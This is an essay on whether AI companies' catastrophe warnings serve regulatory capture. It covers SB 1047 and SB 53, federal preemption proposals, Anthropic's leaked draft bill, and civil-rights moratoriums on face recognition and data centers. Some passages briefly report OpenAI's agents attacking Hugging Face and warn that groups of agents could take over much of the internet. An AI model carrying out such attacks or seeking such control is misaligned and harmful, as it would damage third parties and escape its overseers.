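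The argument has since moved to the detailed rules. In October, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower scope and at least a year to comply. He also complained that the state had published no cost estimate, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). EPIC testified that the draft would let companies that use these systems keep avoiding responsibility. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on 1 January, in *A view from DC* (2026).

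The law's opponents cited cost, liability, investment, constitutional law and the risk of being the only state with such rules, but not existential risk. The law also received sustained attention, as legislators argued about it for two years and held a special session partly for it. Critics can fairly point out that Musk has warned of extinction while his company, xAI, sued to overturn a law against discrimination. That is evidence of his priorities, but xAI's case would have been the same if he had never mentioned extinction. The closest connection between extinction warnings and the opposition to the law is the Justice Department's appeal to "the AI race". AI Now argues that such warnings feed this kind of rivalry, although governments can want to win a race for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

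### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit, education and policing as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

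In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, urged the European Commission to grant a two-year delay. They said that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. When the Commission proposed the postponement that November, its reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, opposed the wider package as an attack on fundamental rights. The missing standards were a fair reason for some delay, but the delay harms people whom biased systems reject in the meantime.

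Critics could point to the act's uneven timetable. Its duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025 and require developers of the most powerful ones to assess systemic risks, including catastrophic ones, while companies selling hiring software have until December 2027 to meet their new duties on bias. Concern about catastrophe may have helped keep the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Those duties were also easier to introduce on time because developers could follow a code of practice finished in July 2025 instead of waiting for the late standards. The business leaders had asked the Commission to pause both sets of duties.

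## What AI companies have sought and gained from regulation

The European executives who asked for a pause in the AI Act wanted lighter duties and cited competitiveness. Critics who allege regulatory capture usually suspect a more devious strategy, in which AI companies warn of catastrophe so that governments will write rules that suit them. If these critics are right, companies should be citing catastrophic risk to seek rules that burden smaller rivals, a mild federal law that replaces stricter state ones, or protection from lawsuits. It would count against the charge if companies resisted binding rules that legislators justified by catastrophic risk, or accepted rules that cost them more than their rivals. A company that fights a safety law may still be protecting its profits, but it isn't doing so by warning of catastrophe.

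According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), federal regulation is most likely when an industry is "more afraid of multiplying state requirements than any single federal rule". A company that starts asking Congress for rules just as the states pass their own may be looking for relief from the state rules.

### Altman's licences and the European lobbying

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to withdraw licences from developers who broke its safety standards. He also said that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating, so the burden on rivals would have depended on how capable a system had to be before Congress required a licence.

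OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act, Time reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained. Some officials wanted to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI replied that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Under this approach, a firm that built a hiring tool with GPT-3, rather than OpenAI, would have to check training data for bias. The text that the European Parliament adopted that June did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's own lobbying achieved.

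No American licensing agency followed, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release, as he was told Europe did, would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A company that wanted licences as a barrier to competitors would have kept asking for them. In Europe, OpenAI got something it wanted by making a technical argument about who should bear a duty, not by warning of extinction.

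### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 was a better test of what companies wanted from regulation than a remark at a hearing, because they had to take a position on a bill that could become law. Its sponsors justified it by catastrophic risk. Its duties would have applied only above $100 million in training costs for a model, which few start-ups spend, so the direct costs would have fallen on the companies whose leaders had been warning about catastrophe.

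OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle frontier safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI 15 months earlier. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered, supported the bill.

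Small developers had an indirect reason to worry about the bill, because start-ups that build on Meta's free models would suffer if Meta stopped publishing them for fear of liability. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill partly on behalf of such start-ups. But most of the large companies also opposed the bill, which counts against the idea that it was a plot by large companies against small ones. Governor Newsom vetoed it, as the large companies opposing it had asked.

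AI companies responded more favorably to SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had already signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law contains a narrower provision of this kind for reporting incidents. Meta called the law "a positive step".

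Anthropic already published safety plans, so SB 53 mostly required its rivals to do what it was doing anyway. This gives Anthropic a small advantage, mainly over rivals of similar size, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The companies had fought a law that required outside audits but were willing to accept SB 53, which doesn't require them.

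### Relief from the states and from lawsuits

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws on frontier models if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It cited the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and the need to stay ahead of China. The request closely matches the prediction about replacing stricter law, except that OpenAI appealed to fear of China rather than of AI itself.

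Amodei, by contrast, opposed the ten-year block on state AI laws that Congress was considering that summer. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued ten years was too long given the pace of the technology, and asked for a national transparency standard. He also said such a standard could eventually supersede state laws, so his objection was to blocking them without a national standard in their place.

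The clearest evidence for regulatory capture on liability comes from Illinois. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was supporting a bill there to shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Victims of such harm would have had no claim against a negligent developer that had published safety reports, which it could write itself.

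### Money for the 2026 elections

In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) describes a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that works to override state AI laws. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races.

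Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports safeguards. That is a little over a fifth of the $190 million from Leading the Future and Meta. The comparison is rough because Public First Action has other donors and Brockman's money is his own, not OpenAI's. Even so, most of the industry's election money opposed the kind of state regulation that extinction warnings encourage.

### Sacks against Anthropic

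David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Timnit Gebru also uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but she wants companies to be accountable under existing law, while Sacks wants fewer state laws regulating them.

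Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The exemption is a good reply to Sacks on SB 53, but a weaker one to the complaint that 50 states might each write a different law, since a start-up can grow past one threshold after another. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so how heavily governments regulate start-ups may affect his own finances.

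He repeated the charge in September 2026. "Go ahead and pace the frontier," he told Altman and Amodei in a post quoted by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. He said they would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding regulation first, and that otherwise he would treat their warnings as another bid for regulatory capture or as an election-season trick.

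### Two blueprints in June 2026

By the summer of 2026 California and New York had laws on frontier models, and Illinois had a similar measure, SB 315. On 2 June OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common parts of these measures into federal law and then override the states. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group.

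A federal testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but could not stop the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan worries most that Congress could override state law in a day, while tests for dangers such as loss of control don't exist yet, so there might be years with neither state rules nor working federal ones. The blueprint was tougher on liability than the Illinois bill OpenAI had backed in April. It said developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection, but left Congress to write the legal standard. OpenAI also promised not to burden start-ups, without saying how large a developer must be before the duties apply. Khan compares the audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor.

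OpenAI's definition of safety covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI, but leaves out discrimination, privacy and fraud. Khan calls this defensible, because the listed risks are the catastrophic ones, and also convenient, because ordinary harms impose most of the continuing costs on a company that sells products. Bias laws could fall outside the override and survive, but the blueprint doesn't specify which would. Of OpenAI's requests, this comes closest to what Gebru describes, because the focus on catastrophe determines what the proposed federal law would leave out.

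Anthropic responded eight days later with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed that government should be able to block a dangerous model, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. A company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to propose a power to block its own products. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The start-up in the earlier compliance example, with revenue of $40 million, would be exempt unless it spent over $1 billion on AI research. Congress could override state safety laws only by passing a law at least as strong, and states would keep their consumer protection laws.

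### The calls to slow down

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let companies and governments control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later, but the statement committed no company to doing so, so the signers gave up little by signing. They did not ask the government to override state law or provide protection from lawsuits.

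OpenAI went further in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company requested testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and mandatory pre-release evaluations. Euronews (2026) called this a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*. The request came after several states had acted, as the Carnegie pattern would predict. But the company was also dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and either pressure could explain the timing.

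Days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, democratic governments would help the industry agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators this access immediately, regardless of what others did.

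Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down, though not stop. Altman says in *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) that OpenAI won't wait for Congress. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, even though his chief AI scientist had signed the July statement. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

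Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which fits the suspicion that the companies wanted permission to cut their spending together. But Meta refused, though it would have saved money too. OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for binding rules under a president who opposed regulation, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to avoid it.

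OpenAI then endorsed the FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte–Trahan bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would override the frontier-safety parts of SB 53 but add the independent audits that SB 53 lacks. Senators were considering a similar exchange in a draft bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

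### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill was much weaker than Anthropic's June proposal, and a private draft is better evidence than a public essay of what a company would settle for.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the leaked bill would have let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so that incident alone would not have met the threshold.

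Under Anthropic's bill, developers could choose and pay their evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects mainly that those evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Both bills would override SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concedes that its provisions on company security and on models escaping containment were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

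The draft left state civil-rights and child-safety laws alone, so a rejected job applicant would have kept any rights she had under them. The states would have lost the power to regulate catastrophic risk, which Anthropic says is its greatest concern.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said the draft turned Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that state courts could still hold developers liable under common law. He promised to revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, thought the limits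 on blocking looked like a choice to put business interests first.

Hashim suggests a motive other than harming competitors, that Anthropic wanted protection from arbitrary orders because the Trump administration had already targeted it. That could explain the provision for a court hearing, which is a sensible safeguard against a vindictive official, but not why evaluators should certify themselves or why state courts should lose a power that the White House doesn't control. For a few weeks OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047 throughout 2024, publicly supported a stronger bill than the one Anthropic was circulating.

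### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a federal law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development as a whole. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This reverses the most damaging part of the October draft. Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology could improve medicine and reduce poverty.

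He also announced two steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check what the schedule would otherwise have been. Still, Sacks and Barrett, from opposite political directions, had both asked for a slowdown without conditions, and Anthropic gets some credit by that standard.

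Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to admire, because Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the legally required length would add 360 to 540. Anthropic was accepting less than a quarter of the delay it thought every company should face. Competition explains the difference, which also shows how little the company would give up voluntarily.

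Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to cost much, though we can't tell from one morning's trading whether they expected it to hurt competitors. On 1 December, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts had warned the proposed law would still allow dangerous progress. Shultz's *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (2026) had made the charge in its title before either of Amodei's essays appeared.

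| Episode | What capture predicts | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's call for licences, 2023 | Continued pressure for licences that keep rivals out | Altman later called approval before release "disastrous" | Against |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Lighter duties, won by warning of catastrophe | OpenAI sought lighter duties with a technical argument | Self-interest, but not through fear |
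| SB 1047, 2024 | Large companies support a catastrophe law | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious support after amendments | Against |
| SB 53, 2025 | Large companies support mild rules that hurt small rivals | Anthropic endorsed it; the heaviest duties spare smaller firms | Weak support |
| OpenAI's requests on state law and liability, 2025–26 | Relief from state rules and lawsuits | OpenAI sought both, citing China and the number of state bills for the first | Self-interest, with little use of fear |
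| Election spending, 2025–26 | Money for candidates who want catastrophe laws | Most of it opposed state regulation; Anthropic's supported safeguards | Mostly against |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | A narrow federal law replaces state laws | OpenAI proposed one limited to catastrophic risks, with no power to block models | Supports |
| Calls to slow down, September 2026 | Companies ask for a slowdown only on terms that suit them | OpenAI and Anthropic sought binding rules and accepted embedded evaluators; Meta dissented | Mixed |
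| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A weak federal law displaces stronger state powers | The draft did this, and Anthropic promised changes after the leak | Strongest support |
| Amodei's second plan, November 2026 | No costly action before a favourable law | Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait | Against, though the cost was modest |

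## Moratoriums that civil-rights groups have sought

Opponents of algorithmic discrimination asked governments to halt AI systems years before any AI company offered to slow down. In May 2019, nearly four years before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Joy Buolamwini told a US House committee that Congress should impose a moratorium on government use of face recognition. Civil-rights organisations have since backed halts to surveillance tools and data center construction, so a general reluctance to stop technology can't explain their distrust of extinction warnings.

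### Face recognition in American cities

In 2018 the ACLU ran photographs of all 535 members of Congress through Rekognition, the face-recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. Rekognition compared them with 25,000 arrest photographs and wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of those 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress, so their risk of a false match was roughly two and a half times that of white members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold at 80% and that police should set it much higher. But 80% was the default, and no law required police to change it.

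The test and Gender Shades gave campaigners evidence of unequal error rates. Even a very low error rate can give police many innocent people to investigate when they search a large database. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and police search ten million driving-licence photographs, each search should return about ten innocent people, and no one else if the culprit has no licence.

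Campaigners disagreed about how long a halt should last. Buolamwini had asked for a moratorium, but in July 2019 Fight for the Future launched a campaign for a permanent federal ban.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to bar city agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed, as did Oakland and Boston. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, went further and also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

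The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 put pressure on suppliers of face recognition. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year to give Congress time to write rules, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said on 11 June that it wouldn't sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it, though it said it had no police customers at the time. Clearview AI and other specialist suppliers kept selling face searches to police.

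### The arrests, and the law since

Later that June the public learned about Robert Williams. Detroit police had arrested him outside his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched blurry security video to his driving-licence photo. A security contractor, who had seen only the video, then picked him out of six photos. This second check added very little evidence, because the software had chosen Williams for looking like the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with the same video.

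In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The New York Times reported that she was the sixth person known to have been wrongly accused after a face search, and that all six were Black. Williams settled with the city in 2024 for $300,000 and new rules that bar police from arresting anyone based solely on a face search or a photo line-up that directly follows one. The rules address what went wrong in his case but still allow the searches, which wouldn't satisfy Fight for the Future.

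Some early victories didn't last. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Virginia effectively banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and let them use it again a year later. New Orleans partly lifted its ban in 2022.

Police also evaded the bans that survived. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies at least five times to run face searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's ordinance allowed only limited searches for suspects in violent crimes.

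Congress has never passed a law specifically governing police use of face recognition. A moratorium bill that Democrats introduced in June 2020, with the ACLU's support, would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology until Congress expressly allowed it and set standards. The bill would also have withheld some grants from state and local police who kept using it. By the end of 2024, about 15 states had some limits on police use. City and state rules don't bind federal agents, and in 2025 ICE began using phones to scan people's faces and identify them.

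### Europe's partial ban

In February 2021, Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European digital rights groups, started an official petition for an EU ban on biometric mass surveillance, which means scanning the faces or bodies of people in public who aren't suspected of anything. The petition collected tens of thousands of signatures, far short of the million that would have obliged the European Commission to respond. But the EU's data-protection authorities called for a similar ban that June, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places.

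Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition to identify people in public, with exceptions that national governments wanted. Police may use it to find a missing person or the victim of a crime such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to trace a suspect in certain listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

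Other prohibitions in the act have fewer exceptions. Nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI did. Companies may not use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

Police may still use face recognition on recorded video. The act treats this as high-risk, so the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the safeguards for it, along with those for hiring software. Recorded video matters to protesters because police can use it to identify them just as well the next morning. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let police use face recognition to find people who attended banned Pride marches. Digital rights groups said the law broke the AI Act, but that depends partly on whether the police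 system counts as live.

Human-rights advocates, some of whom had worked for complete bans on face recognition, complained in Just Security in 2024 that laws like the AI Act exempt the most harmful uses. They blamed national-security arguments and a feeling that widespread AI was inevitable.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The largest moratorium that any of these groups now support is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that is fitted out for the dense, liquid-cooled or power-hungry racks that AI chips need.

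The halt would last until Congress passed laws to meet a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, checking that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Other laws would have to prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and nearby communities could refuse them. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

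The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fine, and a company in a hurry to finish a data center might accept some difficulty getting its next permit.

The bill cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" as one of its reasons. It also quotes the 2023 pause letter, as well as Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis on the need for regulation or a slowdown. If their warnings are meant to serve their companies, they have worked against that aim here, because Sanders uses them to justify stopping the companies' construction. A freeze could still favour some companies over others, since Google would keep its existing capacity while a start-up couldn't build any. The ban on upgrades would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

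*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, announced H.R. 9442 on 24 June. Its summary lists threats to "long-term economic and social stability", whereas the earlier release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed threats to the future of humanity. Both releases quote Ocasio-Cortez on the "existential harm AI poses to our society", and her examples in that statement are immigration surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills.

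The House bill began with nine cosponsors. The Senate bill had none by late April, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. A new version might have better prospects in the House, which Democrats will control. Rep. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a national halt until data centers stop harming "air, water, and power bills", according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). He would require far fewer conditions than Sanders to lift it.

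### Which groups support a national halt

Color Of Change, a racial-justice organisation that campaigns mostly online, endorses the act by name. In its *No New Data Centers* petition, the group says that technology companies are putting data centers in predominantly Black and politically underserved places, and calls this "environmental racism". Its main example is Memphis, where Musk's xAI built a data center.

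MediaJustice, which works on race and technology, supports a national moratorium but does not name the bill. It was among more than 520 organisations, including the Center for Constitutional Rights and GreenLatinos, that signed a letter to Congress in June. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes MediaJustice calling for halts at the local, state and federal levels. The NAACP and the Leadership Conference did not sign the letter, and neither appears to have endorsed the bill.

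The letter, published by Food & Water Watch (2026), overstates one part of its case. It says household electricity prices rose 31% between 2020 and 2025, compared with 4% in the previous five years, and that data centers were largely responsible. Overall consumer prices rose about 25% over the same period, so most of the 31% was ordinary inflation. Electricity did become more expensive relative to other things, after years of becoming cheaper, and data centers may explain some of that.

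AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives a better reason for acting nationally, which is that developers respond to local halts by moving to neighboring jurisdictions. After opposition in Memphis, one project moved to Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. The institute cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, but asks for a "time-bound" moratorium, which the bill does not propose. It also wants any federal rules to let states and cities set stricter ones.

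### What the NAACP has asked for

The NAACP (2026) takes a more conditional position, advising its members in January 2026 to "Call for Moratoriums When Needed". It wants a pause on new or expanding AI data centers until a community has full information about each project, monitoring of its air, water and soil, and proper oversight. The same document also recommends public-records requests, better permits, and agreements that guarantee local benefits.

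When Baltimore's council passed a one-year moratorium in May, the NAACP (2026) applauded the decision, said its own research had contributed to it, and hoped other cities would do the same. The NAACP is also suing xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that it says pollute the air without a permit.

Its St. Louis branch preferred to bargain. City planners had rejected a ban on the largest data centers and instead proposed zoning rules in Board Bill 49. The branch's president, Adolphus Pruitt, testified in July that the bill should require enforceable benefit agreements, local hiring, goals for minority- and women-owned contractors, and public reports on energy and water use. According to the St. Louis American, he also wanted to replace a fixed distance of 600 feet from homes with a consent process for adjacent property owners, like the one for liquor licences. That would give those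 owners real power but might leave tenants with none. Pruitt suggested spending data-center revenue on job training, telehealth and AI education in North St. Louis. The City of St. Louis (2026) announced that aldermen had advanced the bill on 28 August.

"AI is inevitable," Pruitt told the aldermen. "Equity in AI is not." AlgorithmWatch and AI Now see talk of inevitability as a way to rule out refusing AI. Pruitt used it to argue for a larger share of the proceeds. That is a reasonable tactic if the city is going to approve the building anyway, but a harmful one if residents could have stopped it.

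In October the NAACP released a voter tool, *Climate on Your Ballot*, with Young, Gifted & Green, a Black environmental group from Memphis that had signed the June letter. According to *Data Center Coming to Your Neighborhood?* (Mahoney, 2026), the tool tracks 1,727 data centers and lets people see where candidates stand and press those who haven't answered. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental justice, said Black communities were bearing the brunt of climate decisions without having a voice in them. A local moratorium gives residents time to take part in such decisions.

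### Halts and oversight

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West argue that companies still need to be held accountable. A ban on new construction does nothing about pollution from existing data centers, and a one-year halt leaves a city no better regulated if it writes no rules before the halt ends. California's body-camera ban ended in much the same way. The objection applies less to the Sanders bill, which would require public reports on every AI data center and keep the halt in place until new laws passed. Even so, employers would continue to use existing models to reject job applicants while Congress debated those laws.

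The halts these groups support all concern activities that outsiders can identify, such as face searches or building sites, though a search is much easier to hide. In each case, supporters can name people already harmed, like Williams or the residents near xAI's turbines. A public body also has the authority to enforce each halt, although San Francisco and New Orleans show how poorly a city may supervise its own police.

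Most of the moratoriums also have a time limit or a condition for ending. Baltimore's ends after a year, and the NAACP's would end when a community has information, monitoring and oversight. The outright bans in San Francisco and the EU have neither, because their supporters object to the practice however well it works.

Color Of Change has endorsed a bill whose conditions go beyond present harms. The bill would freeze data center construction until federal reviewers can check that AI products do not threaten humanity's future, although the group's own petition is about utility bills, air and water. A utility regulator can measure whether a data center has raised electricity bills, but there is no agreed test for a threat to humanity, so that condition could keep the moratorium in force long after the others had been met.

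## How these groups have answered calls to pause or ban advanced AI

Calls to halt advanced AI are more awkward for these groups than calls to halt face recognition or data center construction. People who want to halt advanced AI usually give extinction as a main reason, and many of them work for organisations that the critics distrust. A group that signs such a call publicly supports that reason as well as the halt.

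### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the six months, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The signers also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, and liability for harm.

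The pause would have applied only to training more powerful models. Under its terms, the employer in the earlier hiring example could have kept its model or replaced it with GPT-4. But the signers did ask developers to improve existing systems, and listed eight qualities to aim for, including accuracy, transparency and loyalty, but not fairness.

No leading company paused. Musk, one of the best-known signers, had registered xAI in Nevada earlier that month, and he launched it in July.

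### What the Stochastic Parrots authors objected to

The first work the letter cited as evidence of AI's risks was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objecting much less to the letter's recommendations than to its reasons.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with parts of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. They agreed that people should be able to tell synthetic media from real media, and said their 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" had already proposed watermarking. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide how far AI goes, but they didn't want to leave the decision to academics enjoying an "AI summer" either, because they thought most of them depended on Silicon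 Valley for money.

Their main objection was that fear of imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations. They blamed longtermism for this focus and said the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "None" is too strong, because the signers had asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, and watermarking is a partial remedy for that. The criticism is fair on exploited workers and stolen data, and would have been fair on discrimination, which the signers also left out.

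The signers of the pause letter expected AI to disrupt economies and democracies, and wanted institutions that could cope with the disruption. Gebru and colleagues replied that companies had chosen to race for profit, and that this was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Their objection is that a pause does too little, since it changes only the speed of the race, and this objection would not apply to a ban.

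They also found an embarrassing footnote in which the signers gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. Eugenics had already caused catastrophic harm before it was paused. In the United States alone, state programmes sterilised more than 60,000 people.

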